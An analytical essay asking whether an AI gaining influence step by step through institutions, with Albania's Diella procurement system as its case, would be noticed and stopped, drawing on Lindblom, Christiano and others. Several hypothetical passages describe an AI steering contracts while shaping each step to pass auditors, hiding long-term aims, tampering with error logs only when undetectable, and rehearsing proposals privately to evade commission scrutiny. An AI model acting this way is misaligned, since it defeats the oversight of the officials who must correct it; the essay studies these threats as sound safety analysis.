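# Would an AI that gains influence step by step through institutions be noticed and stopped?

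## What muddling through means for an AI

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often imagine a system far more capable than any human that plans a route to control over a society and then follows it. Others doubt that any mind could make such a plan, because they think societies are too complicated and too full of people who react to whatever the planner does. An AI that wanted power would then have to act as governments and firms usually do, by making a small change, looking at the result and making another. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom called this muddling through. If an AI has to muddle through, people may have time to see its influence growing and correct it. But each change may also look harmless, and the changes together may leave the AI in a position nobody can undo.

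Government purchasing shows how this might happen. Suppose a ministry brings in an AI to check whether bids for public contracts include all the required documents. The AI does this well, and the next quarter it also drafts the technical specifications. Later it proposes the price ceiling, and then it ranks the bids. Nobody in the ministry has decided that an AI should choose the state's suppliers, but the official who approves the rankings has never found a reason to overrule one.

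Albania is publicly attempting something similar. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would be minister of state in charge of public procurement. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025) points out that the title has no legal force because the constitution reserves the office for humans. Rama still said that bids had been "definitively removed from the hands of ministers" (MercoPress, 2025). In a later speech published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, he said that the work of moving the whole process to AI was well advanced and that much of the workflow no longer involved people. A commission would still make the final decision, using information supplied by Diella.

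Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). He said in his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, that Diella would oversee drafting specifications, calculating price ceilings and evaluating bids, while people would still make the decisions. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, and expected the two to have "much greater control over the process", as Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported.

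It is hard to judge from these statements how much say the AI has. In September 2025 ministers had supposedly lost control of tenders. Fourteen months later Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj, in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, spoke of AI in procurement as a target for the autumn of the following year. Nearly all of these statements describe the government's own intentions, and an outsider cannot learn from them how often an official has overruled the system. People are pushing for the AI's larger role, and nothing in the statements suggests that Diella itself wants anything.

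### Root and branch

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. Under what Lindblom calls the root method, the administrator lists every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth giving up for a given amount of another. He then lists every possible policy, from abolishing all prices and markets to removing all public controls, compares them using economic theory, and chooses the one that scores highest.

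An administrator who muddles through, or uses the branch method, sets one fairly simple goal, such as stable prices, takes a few other goals into account and disregards the rest. He compares the few policies that come to mind, most of them close to the present one, and picks one. He expects it to work only in part, so he expects to face the same problem again before long.

University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a summary of the article, contrasts how the two methods judge a policy. Under the root method, a policy is good if it is the best means to an agreed end. Under the branch method, it is good if the analysts agree on it, even if they want it for different reasons. A proposal to give a procurement AI a little more discretion could easily pass the branch method's test. The finance ministry might support it to lower costs, and the anti-corruption office might support it to reduce the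 number of people handling the money. Neither would need a view on where such steps lead. The branch method also leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values because no one has time to consider them all, and the AI's growing influence in the ministry could easily be among them.

Lindblom thought the root method impossible for complex problems because limited intellect and limited information prevent a complete overview. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), he defined intellect as the ability to grasp, calculate and remember. He used the example of the US federal budget, whose main document then ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings. Someone who mastered every page would still lack most of the relevant information about the economy and what citizens want. Dividing the work among committees eases these limits but doesn't remove them,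 because someone at the top still has to coordinate the parts, some questions are too closely connected to separate, subordinates slant what they report, and each subdivision develops its own goals.

Besides complexity, Lindblom's other objection to the root method was that it needs a ranking of ends before the analysis starts, which a society cannot provide. One citizen may want a tax cut for its own sake, while another wants it as a way to reach full employment. Lindblom thought that a government survives by acting on their agreement about the tax cut without requiring them to agree on its purpose.

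In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) judged that the evidence for both parts of the criticism, the mental limits of individuals and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy, has grown stronger since 1959. By his account, muddling through has almost disappeared as one coherent strategy, though its separate rules of thumb are thriving in applied fields. The evidence on mental limits is about humans, so we should ask which parts still apply before extending it to AI.

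### How much of this applies to a very capable AI

Of these limits, the limit on intellect applies least to an AI. A system that can read the whole budget and all the hearings in an afternoon is much less constrained by it. The system could also divide the work among copies of itself, and if the copies share a goal, they might slant their reports to each other less than rival subcommittees do. An AI with a settled goal of its own also doesn't need to rank other people's ends before it can plan, but it still has to deal with disagreement over values among the people whose cooperation it needs.

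Missing information is harder to overcome by thinking. A procurement AI does not know a bidder's real costs or which official has a cousin in the construction business, and often nobody has written these things down. Other actors also react. If the formula for scoring bids changes, firms change their bids, which can make a previously accurate forecast wrong. Rama expects a phase in which losing bidders want to check every page of the process. Some effects also show up only when somebody acts. Whether a commission will sign a ranking without reading the file depends on its members and the pressures they are under, and the practical way to find out is to give them one.

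These arguments make a complete plan for a whole society look unreliable, so even a brilliant planner has a reason to rely on feedback instead. They don't prove that a leap to power is impossible. Parts of a society are much simpler than the whole, and an AI might be able to plan thoroughly within one of them, such as a payment system whose rules it can read in full.

*Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (Lindblom, 1979) separates two ideas that readers of his earlier article had tended to confuse. Incremental politics is change by small steps, whatever the thinking behind them. Incremental analysis is a limited way of studying options. In its simplest form, analysts consider only policies that differ a little from the present one. A fuller form, which Lindblom called disjointed incrementalism, adds more shortcuts. Analysts focus more on ills that need a remedy than on ideals, they try policies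 and revise them, and many participants with different interests each analyse a part of the problem. He recommended a still broader approach, strategic analysis, which means using any carefully chosen set of shortcuts for a problem too big to solve completely.

The size of a political change reveals little about the quality of the thinking behind it. A parliament may study a vast reform in detail and pass only a small part of it, and a government may make a huge change without studying it at all. An AI could be in the parliament's position. Ministries, courts and competitors may allow it only small steps, even though it is far better than any official at picking the move that leaves the most options open, noticing early which moves failed, and revising. The need to take small steps is therefore poor evidence that an AI is weak.

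### Influence, and what it would take to catch it

Influence is the ability to change what an institution decides or does, with or without formal authority. The Albanian commission keeps formal authority over contracts, but if it bases its decisions on information that Diella selects and arranges, Diella has influence too. One way to measure how much would be to check how often the commission departs from what Diella supplies. Formally, the commission is a veto point, meaning a person, body or right whose refusal is enough to block a change.

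Gaining influence through small steps is an incremental strategy, whether or not anyone planned where the steps lead. A step is the change in one period, and the running total is all the change since a fixed starting point. In the invented ministry above, the step in any quarter is one more task for the AI, and the running total is the power to choose the state's suppliers.

Decisive power is enough influence that the remaining actors can no longer reverse the outcome, even by acting together. This is a high bar. If a ministry acting alone can't take its purchasing back from an AI, but could do so jointly with the courts and parliament, the AI has a great deal of influence but not decisive power. The bar may be lower in practice, since the actors have to agree to act.

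Growth in influence is observable if people able to act on it can recognise it before it becomes decisive. When a losing bidder spots a pattern in contract awards, the growth is observable only if a court or a minister can come to see the pattern too. Rama has promised that anyone may check the Albanian process by hand. If the government keeps that promise, each award will be open to inspection, but it is unclear whether anyone will examine the awards together.

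A growth in influence is interruptible if people can halt or reverse it with no more disruption than they are willing to accept. An off switch does not guarantee this. Under the Media and Information Agency's version of the Albanian plan, firms will stop collecting documents for their bids, because Diella will draw on more than 40 public registers. The government has also moved procurement out of the ministries into a single central purchasing body. After some years, officials could presumably still turn Diella off, but they would then have to rebuild the paper-based process, and they might decide to keep the AI instead.

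### Three ways the steps could come about

An AI might seek power and hide that it is doing so. The procurement AI could word specifications to gradually steer contracts towards the firm that runs the AI's servers, with a plausible technical reason each time. Because it chooses its steps partly for how they will look to an auditor, the auditor's lack of alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

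An AI might also seek power only by means that people openly accept. It does good work, points to its record, asks for wider authority and gets it. Officials approve every step, so an auditor would find nothing hidden. They may have no reason to refuse the next step, given that they had none to refuse the last. People disagree about whether this is worrying, because humans gain influence in the same way and their colleagues usually see it as normal career progress. But an AI might not have to retire, as human officials do, and it could work in every ministry at once.

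The influence of many AI systems might also grow without any of them seeking it, as offices and firms each hand over a little more work because it is convenient. Lindblom described this pattern in the US budget long before AI could have contributed to it. He wrote that a policy is often "simply upon us without deliberate and explicit choice", and that a deficit can result from many decisions, none of which was a decision to run one. On present evidence, Diella and Gjoni fit this pattern, except that a government with a declared aim is driving the change.

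### The optimistic argument

The hope that muddling through makes AI safer rests on an argument with four premises.

1. An AI can gain influence only by small steps.
2. Small steps are slow.
3. People see slow change.
4. People can stop what they see.

If all four premises hold, people can stop an AI's influence from growing before it becomes decisive power. Each premise can be false while the others are true, so all four together are less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but this argument would not support it.

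The claim about small steps fails if some important part of society is simple enough to plan completely. It also fails if people take a large step on the AI's behalf. Rama declared in a single announcement that ministers no longer controlled tenders, despite the complexity of Albanian society. Such a large step may be very easy to notice, in which case the outcome is still fine even though the argument fails.

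An AI that takes many small steps a day could gain a lot of influence in a month. Lindblom argued in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can outpace an occasional large one. He also thought that small steps let people watch the results and correct mistakes, but an official who compares this quarter's step with last quarter's may never see how much influence the AI has gained in total. People who do notice will not stop it if they have no veto, cannot agree among themselves, or think they would lose too much by stopping it.

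Which premise is most doubtful depends on whether an AI is seeking power, and how. If an AI conceals what it is doing, the most doubtful premise is that people see slow change. If it rises by accepted means, people can still see the change, but it is doubtful that they would stop it, because those who would have to refuse have been agreeing all along. If no AI seeks power, the premise that the steps are small loses its support, because it rested on the limits of what a planner can foresee and nobody is planning. The steps then stay small only as long as offices happen to hand over their work in small pieces.

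## The case that gradual influence would be seen and corrected

People who expect humans to catch a slow growth in AI influence have four separate reasons. An AI that learns by trying things has to show others what it tries. High intelligence may help surprisingly little with long-range plans. Institutions decide how much an AI may do, and they change slowly. An AI that gains influence usually takes it from somebody, who then has a reason to object. The second reason supports the premise that an AI can only take small steps, and the others mostly concern whether people would see those steps in time and be able to stop them.

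### Trial and error happens in the open

An AI that wants more say in a ministry can't practise in private, as a chess program can by playing against itself, if it has to try its proposals on the officials themselves. If a commission objects to a price ceiling it proposes, the AI and everyone on the commission learn something from the attempt.

In his 1979 defence of small changes, Lindblom adds that people watch the elements of a policy more carefully when a government handles them one at a time. A ministry that lets an AI set only the price ceilings this year can compare them with last year's. If it also handed over the specifications and the ranking of bids, and costs then rose, it would struggle to work out why.

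An AI that has to take many steps also gives people many chances to notice. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each step that some official recognises it as a bid for influence, and that these chances are independent. After 40 steps, the chance that someone has recognised at least one is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). An AI that could gain the same influence in one step would run the 5% risk only once.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the chance of noticing each step is independent of the others. If officials miss the first step because it looks like ordinary good service, they will probably miss the other 39 for the same reason, and the total chance of detection may stay close to 5%.

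Lindblom's governments watch the results of their policies because they want the policies to work. When an AI with aims of its own takes the step, the officials look at whether the tender went well, but the AI looks at whether the officials objected. Feedback then helps the AI avoid getting caught. After twenty proposals it may know which kinds of justification the commission reads closely and which it skips. The commission can learn too, and it can change the rules, for example by demanding a written reason for every price ceiling. But it will only think of doing so if some of the early attempts go visibly wrong, and a very capable AI might make so few visible mistakes that people get hardly any practice at catching it.

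An AI could also do some of its trial and error in private, by testing hundreds of proposals on a model of the commission's past rulings and bringing only the promising ones to the ministry. The better the model, the more this would hide. From past rulings, the AI could predict how the commission would treat a late bid, but probably not how it would respond to a suggestion that it give up its vote, because nobody has suggested that before. So the exposure argument seems strongest for the unusual steps, which are also the ones people most need to see.

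### Foresight pays less in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that a future AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields. But they doubt that this would let it outmanoeuvre a whole society over several years.

Their case depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. They define an agent as having a goal if, looking back, the simplest explanation of its actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. Winning a chess game and designing a cheap bridge that can carry a certain amount of traffic are short-term goals. Other people can evaluate the bridge's design on its own merits before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as maximising a country's GDP over the next generation, needs planning on a scale of time, complexity and number of people comparable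 to taking over the world. Nobody can assess a strategy for maximising GDP over a generation with much confidence until somebody has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman argue that humans would lose control only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that there will be a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second is that in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They include the second because the AI would be competing with humans who have AI engineers, analysts and security experts working for them on short-term tasks. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI staff competing against an all-AI firm, and they expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage.

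Forecasts get less accurate further into the future, however clever the forecaster is. Models that use heavy computation beat simple rules at predicting the weather days or weeks ahead, but further out their errors grow until they do no better than a simple baseline. Barak and Edelman think something similar happens in economies and politics, where large numbers of people react to one another. If so, extra intelligence would help most with medium-range forecasts, which are neither trivial nor hopeless.

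Training an AI to plan far ahead is also difficult. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when they succeed. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a chance *q* of leading to a dead end. The system then reaches the reward with probability (1 − *q*)^*H*. If *q* is 1%, it succeeds 37% of the time when the task has 100 steps, but only about once in 23,000 attempts when it has 1,000. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try again, but an AI working in a ministry can't. This part of the essay is dated, because reinforcement learning had little success outside games in 2022 and developers have since used it widely to train models on coding and other work with many steps. It is still hard to see how anyone could train a system by having it repeat a ten-year political campaign a thousand times.

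Barak and Edelman also cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, in which men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above average, although they earned three times as much as the doctors, and mayors scored about 0.6 above. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, roughly three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about AI, because firms also choose chief executives for their charisma and connections, and the high pay could mean that small differences in ability matter a great deal at the top. We also can't infer much about a system far outside the human range by comparing humans with one another.

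If Barak and Edelman are right, though, supervision becomes easier. They contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve a figure that people understand, such as market share. The chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess engine's queen sacrifice that only an enormous tree of moves can justify. Its employers would have to trust it blindly, and would benefit only if they kept doing so. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies bring an advantage in the real world. If they don't, an AI would have to gain influence through recommendations that people can check one by one.

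Critics doubt that training an AI on short tasks would keep its aims short-term. Suppose a firm rewards an AI for software that appears to work well, and the AI discovers it can earn more reward by tampering with the error logs. A month later the firm finds out and trains it to stop. The AI may learn to leave the logs alone, or it may learn to tamper only when nobody will find out a month later, which requires looking further ahead than before. Or suppose 5% of the firm's AI systems had long-term aims from the start, and only they avoided tampering that the firm would eventually detect. The firm would keep those systems and discard the rest, even though it only wanted good software. An AI that already has a long-term aim also has a reason to do well on its short tasks, because training is then less likely to change that aim.

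Barak and Edelman argued that short-term training would consistently produce a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal correlated with doing well at the short-term objective. Their second hypothesis holds only if nearly every powerful AI develops long-term aims. If only some do, people can still get help from the others. But people would have to know which are which, and an AI hiding a long-term aim would try to behave exactly like one that had none.

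A different objection is that an AI may not need to predict much. Temperatures vary around an average, but money, technology and authority can keep growing for a long time. Someone who has no idea what next year's crisis will be can still be confident that more money and allies will help. Suppose an AI makes 1% of a government's decisions and that share grows by a tenth every quarter. It would be making half of them after a little over ten years, without the AI or anyone else having to forecast anything.

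A defender of the essay could reply that steady trends are simple, so humans can see and exploit them as easily as an AI can. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would outplan everyone, but it is less reassuring about influence, because the AI in this example gains its growing share by being good at the work. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be far better than humans at many short-term tasks, which gives offices a reason to keep handing those tasks over, whether or not any AI can predict events ten years ahead.

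### Institutions decide what an AI may do

An AI that can rank bids perfectly has no power over contracts until somebody lets it rank them. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this difference between what a system can do and what people allow it to affect. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Organisations likewise have to change their procedures, staff and rules to use AI, and these changes are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

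Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to demand evidence at each stage. A system would have to perform reliably in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, so one that misunderstands its instructions or lacks common sense would fail early. In the ministry, an AI that rejected valid documents would not be allowed to write specifications. People could hold it back without understanding its inner workings, by declining to give it the next job.

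The Albanian case offers some support, since Albania gave an AI a title in one announcement but had still not finished reorganising the work more than a year later.

Barak and Edelman think shrewd corporate boards are unlikely to blindly trust an AI chief executive, since people already disagree about how to evaluate human ones. Boards also have a selfish reason for caution. A factory's pollution mostly harms its neighbours, but a firm that employs a dishonest accountant suffers the losses itself and will pay for audits even if no law requires them. If an untrustworthy AI, like the accountant, mostly harms the organisation that uses it, organisations will do much of the checking voluntarily.

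However, a firm is motivated to get rid of the losses it can see. Suppose an AI falsifies some invoices, and a standard training technique makes the false invoices disappear. The firm has solved its immediate problem. Finding out whether the AI has become honest or only more careful not to get caught would cost more, and the firm may never benefit from knowing. If the AI later did serious harm, much of that harm might fall on other people, which makes the comparison with pollution look stronger than it did at first.

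Competition could also make boards less cautious. If AI systems with long-term goals gave firms even a modest advantage, almost all firms might adopt them unless regulators stopped them or the industry agreed not to. Refusing to appoint an AI would deny it formal authority, but would do little to limit its influence if the board instead appointed a person who does whatever the AI recommends. That person would get the salary and the credit, so he would have little reason to mention the arrangement.

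The deeper difficulty is that an AI's success at one stage is limited evidence of how it would use more power at the next. A ministry might extend an AI's authority because it has checked documents well, but the ministry would know much less about what the AI would do with the power to choose suppliers. An incompetent AI would fail the early tests, and one that concealed its aims clumsily might too, but an AI that rises by accepted means would pass them all. Slow adoption is still valuable because it gives people years to ask whether they want an AI to have this influence, though it helps only if someone does ask.

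### Rivals keep watch

Lindblom argued that when one agency neglected an important value, another agency or group would often make that value its main concern. He did not expect any official to watch everything. In 1959 he pointed out that no part of the US government attempted a complete overview of policy on income distribution. A policy emerged anyway, as farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and others each pursued their own interests and adjusted to what the rest did. Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism* (2011), lists this process, known as partisan mutual adjustment, among the five basic assumptions of Lindblom's theory.

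For AI, this means that people can notice the effects of a system's influence without working out what it is planning. A losing bidder only has to notice that it keeps losing, and a union only has to notice that the ministry has stopped hiring. Each watches a small area closely because it has something to lose there. Together, such groups can be quite good at noticing problems, even when everyone involved is busy and rather selfish.

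The economist Tyler Cowen relies on a similar idea in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), his response to a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how small advances in AI could lead humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state. Cowen calls their argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but is very far from convinced. He points out that even before AI, a single person had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him. Yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals, because there isn't enough collusion. He thinks AI systems would have the same trouble colluding. American and Chinese systems, for example, are unlikely to collude much with each other, just as the "evil rich people" of different countries don't. He also expects ownership of AI to be fairly decentralised, given how cheaply people were already copying the models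 of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He suspects that a serious attempt to model worldwide collusion among AIs would make "checks and balances forever" look by far the more likely outcome.

Cowen is persuasive about AI systems that have to agree on a plan, because they would have different owners and instructions, and any of them might gain by exposing the others. But rival systems can each increase AI's influence without agreeing on anything. Suppose two firms sell procurement AI to the same ministry. If one firm's system favours certain suppliers, the other firm will readily report it. Neither firm will report that the ministry now depends too heavily on procurement AI, because both sell it. Similarly, two countries might each hand military planning to AI for fear that the other will do it first. The rivalry that Cowen relies on as a check would then cause generals in both countries to lose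 influence.

Rivals notice when one of them gains at another's expense. This makes them useful against an AI that secretly steers contracts to one supplier, since the other suppliers lose money. They are much less useful when AI takes over work throughout a government and no competitor is worse off. Lindblom's process depends on someone objecting, and the officials who lose influence may not object because they are glad to be rid of the work.

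Cowen might answer that humans never had this influence. He asks when they were ever in control, and nobody does steer a whole culture or economy. However, if no one has ever been in control, it is harder to be confident that someone will correct a change that most people come to dislike. His checks and balances would prevent any one AI from dominating the others, but in his short response he does not settle whether humans would still be among those doing the checking.

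### When trial and error corrects mistakes

Even where people watch closely, small steps don't always lead to correction. In the 1970s many organisation theorists recommended decentralised decisions and disjointed incrementalism as the rational way to handle complex problems. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, objected that the value of this approach depends on the problem, and set out four conditions that make it less useful. Bendor (1995), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, built a formal model because the informal debate had been inconclusive.

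Bendor first examined two of Lindblom's less controversial claims, that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly and to have several decision makers working on it. In his model, both claims are true if different areas of policy do not conflict, or conflict only in certain ways, but both can be false with other realistic kinds of conflict. He found even less support for Lindblom's best-known claim, that it is better to search close to the present policy, which was invalid in many plausible situations.

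Conflict between offices can spoil this process of trial and error. Suppose a ministry gives its AI more discretion to speed up tenders. This makes the anti-corruption office's audits harder, so the office demands detailed logs of every decision. The logs are too long for anyone to read, so the office gets an AI to read them. Both offices have noticed a problem and corrected it, and AI has more influence after each correction. More rounds of trial and error would not help unless somebody treated the growth in influence as a problem in its own right.

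Trial and error also needs prompt feedback, because people can't learn from a step if they take the next one before they can evaluate it. When an AI used in procurement makes an ordinary error, such as rejecting valid documents, the bidder will complain within days. But nobody complains when an official stops reading the files. The damage might appear years later, when the AI makes a serious mistake and the official no longer knows enough to spot it. Lindblom himself became less hopeful about timing. According to Atkinson's *Lindblom's lament* (2011), he wrote in 1990 that enlightenment tends to arrive late.

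It also matters whether small steps have small effects. Most tasks a ministry hands over probably do. If the AI starts checking signatures as well as dates, little changes. But letting it choose which figures the commission sees may look like another minor task, yet affect every later decision. Or the ministry may leave a retiring engineer's post unfilled, as it did with the last three, and only afterwards discover that she was the last person who could estimate the cost of a road without the AI.

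The hardest condition to meet is that there are no thresholds. Decisive power is a threshold by definition, and anything people learn from crossing it comes too late to use. The optimists are right about the outcome if no AI can ever gain decisive power. If one can, people would have to stop well short of the threshold without knowing from experience where it is.

Finally, people must be able to undo their mistakes, which Pal lists among the assumptions behind incrementalism. This assumption fits an AI's first months in a ministry well, when officials still know how to do the work, the old forms are still available, and a manager can quickly take a task back. It becomes less true with every year of successful use. AI influence therefore comes closest to meeting the conditions for trial and error while it is small, when people have the least reason to correct it.

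## The case that small steps add up to decisive power

The optimistic argument holds only if change by small steps is slow. Lindblom doubted that it is, because speed depends on how often people take steps as well as on how big the steps are. Small steps can be frequent because they "do not rock the boat", whereas a drastic proposal alarms everyone who might lose by it, and the fight over it can last for years and change nothing.

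Two hypothetical countries are moving decisions about public contracts from officials to an AI. In the first, parliament passes a reform every four years that transfers 20% of all the decisions. In the second, offices transfer 1% of the total every week without a vote. The second country reaches 20% in the twentieth week and has transferred every decision before the end of the second year. Even if only one weekly attempt in ten succeeded, it would transfer almost 21% in four years (208 weeks × 0.1 × 1%), slightly more than the reform.

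This assumes that every step increases the AI's influence. When one office takes a task back from the AI, it cancels out another office handing one over, so frequent steps add up quickly only if something keeps pushing them in one direction.

Applying the same formula to every action of a system that acts thousands of times a day would overstate its gains. If each of 1,000 daily actions gave an AI one ten-thousandth of a percentage point more influence, it would gain about 36 points a year, but most of its actions use influence it already has. Ranking one more bid, for example, adds almost none. The AI gains influence when people change a rule or a habit, such as when a commission stops asking for a second opinion, and people change their habits much more slowly than an AI acts. The exception is steps that no human has to agree to, such as one AI system delegating work to another or accepting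 a price that another proposes, which could follow each other as fast as the machines can run.

### Who holds the vetoes

Lindblom thought modest changes came too seldom in American politics because so many people and bodies could veto them. For someone worried about AI, however, those vetoes are a protection.

A hypothetical ministry needs approval from a legal office, the finance ministry, a data protection authority and an audit court each time it extends its procurement AI's authority. Each office takes a month and refuses one request in five, independently of the others. A request therefore takes four months and has about a 41% chance of passing (0.8⁴), so the ministry can make three a year and expect roughly one to succeed. If all four offices use AI to read the file and draft the opinion, each approval takes a day. If they all use the same system, they will tend to object to the same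 requests, and the share that passes will rise towards 80%. The ministry can also submit many more requests, so the four vetoes still exist in law but do little to limit the AI's authority.

AI could also make vetoes stronger. An auditor using a good AI system might find a pattern of favouritism that a tired clerk would have missed. A lot depends on who chose the system, what the auditor asked it to look for, and whether the auditor still reads enough to disagree with it.

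Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states work through people who can refuse. Most citizens pay their taxes without being forced, officials use discretion when they apply a law, and soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd. A government that treats its own security forces badly enough risks a coup, or at least finds that nobody defends it against one. The power to refuse gives these people informal vetoes that appear in no constitution. A law requiring a minister's signature on every contract would preserve the minister's veto, but not these informal ones if AI took over the jobs of the people who hold them.

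### Steps too small to resist

The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to him. The economist Thomas Schelling later applied the idea to the Cold War. A state could start an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and enlarge it so gradually that its opponent never faced the dramatic challenge it had promised to meet.

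Schelling also gave a more everyday example, which Athenarium quotes. A child who has been told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and soon he is wading. A parent who wants to object has to explain what is different from a minute ago.

Each step can also have an innocent explanation. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates this with a scenario in Berlin. The Soviets send a division to keep things calm after some border clashes. The East Germans close the corridor to West Berlin, citing their sovereign right, and then offer to supply the city. At every stage, Western leaders have to decide whether this is the invasion they promised to resist, and they can find a reason to say it isn't.

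Salami tactics can defeat even someone who sees exactly where they lead, unless one refusal settles the matter or the last extensions of authority do much more harm than the first. Suppose an official thinks each extension of an AI's authority does one unit of harm, and that blocking it would do three units through delays and quarrels. If he allows 40 extensions, he accepts 40 units of harm. That can look foolish afterwards, because a single refusal at the start might have prevented them all for three units. But if the supplier simply asks again each quarter, 40 refusals would do 120 units of harm, so he does less harm by giving way.

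According to Maass, salami tactics, or taking small gains one at a time, are attractive to a state when retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, there are easy opportunities for gains, and the state can calm fears about what comes next. A useful AI meets some of these conditions, because its good record calms fears and officials seldom take back a task that is going well. Cold War governments, however, tolerated small losses because resisting them risked nuclear war, whereas a ministry that turns down its AI risks something like a late tender. People should therefore be able to resist an AI much more than the West could resist Moscow. But the West knew it had an adversary, and a ministry that thinks of its AI as good software won't be watching for its next small gain.

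### A sum that nobody chose

Salami tactics require someone to plan the steps, but small decisions can also add up to a large change that nobody planned. The American economist Alfred Kahn gave the example of the passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York, in *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966). The trains ran in all weathers, but travellers used them in bad weather and preferred to drive, fly or take the bus when it was good. This deprived the railway of the income it needed, and the service closed, although no traveller had ever faced a choice between keeping the railway and losing it.

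In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces, Kahn drew the general lesson that when the market responds to the combined small choices of a hundred consumers, those same consumers might have voted against the result if anyone had put it to them. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which people choose.

People who can do a job without AI are in the same position as the railway. Suppose a government keeps a team of forty who can evaluate tenders by hand. Every office wants the team to exist, but uses the AI for ordinary tenders and calls in the team only when something looks strange. Before long the team has three cases a month, which is too little work to sustain it, and the finance ministry closes it.

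In this story, the finance ministry does eventually face the larger decision of whether to close the team. Kahn similarly observed that businesses make larger choices than their customers because they have to add up what many customers will do. The ministry could ask what the country would lose if nobody could check the AI by hand, but it will probably ask whether three cases a month justify forty salaries, much as the railway company counted tickets. This could be a good moment for correction if it were someone's job to raise the first question.

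Kahn said only that consumers would not *necessarily* have voted for the result, and often they would have. Nobody voted to give up candles, for example, but few people want to go back to them. Someone who calls the growth of AI influence a tyranny of small decisions still has to give a reason to think people would reject the outcome.

### Gains that make the next gain easier

Growth is harder to contain when each gain helps produce the next. A firm that makes money from AI can spend some of it lobbying for rules that favour AI. An AI that advises on the budget can recommend buying more AI, perhaps sincerely. Competition has the same effect without lobbying or advice.

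*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI as a matter of national security, describes how competition could shift authority to AI step by step. A manager who keeps decisions in human hands loses business to rivals who don't. Once AI sets the pace in an industry, everyone needs more AI to keep up. The systems begin with emails and paperwork, then run departments, and eventually manage supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. By then, switching them off would deprive people of their livelihoods. Authority passes to the systems through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, and neither the managers nor the AI systems need to want this outcome.

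Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that some of this change may be sudden, with automation hitting entire sectors at once. Everyone would notice that, but they might miss that decisions are moving along with the jobs. The rest of the proposal also shows how strong the pressure to adopt AI is. It recommends that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, since a force without AI would be outmatched. The proposal does list keeping meaningful human control among the problems to solve. But it also explains clearly how a series of reasonable steps could cost people control, and adopting AI in the military would be another such step.

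### Systems that aim at targets and systems that aim at influence

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In one, AI systems pursue targets that people gave them, and in the other, some systems seek influence for themselves. He thinks the familiar picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, is probably wrong.

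The story about targets starts with trial and error, which works best on goals that people can measure quickly. You can try different messages to see which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but that method won't help Bob work out whether voting for her would lead to the kind of society he wants. AI will make measurable tasks much easier, so institutions will become very good at reaching their targets but not much better at what the targets were supposed to stand for. A police force told to reduce reported crime may discourage people from reporting it. A procurement AI told to reduce appeals from losing bidders might learn to write rejections too long to contest.

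At first people notice such failures and improve the targets. But as the systems get more complicated, improving the targets becomes too hard for unaided humans, so they hand that job to AI too and judge its work by another target. Reformers eventually find millions of systems working against them, because a reform would lower the numbers those systems exist to raise. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and experts would honestly disagree about whether AI was serving the public any worse than shareholders and corrupt officials had.

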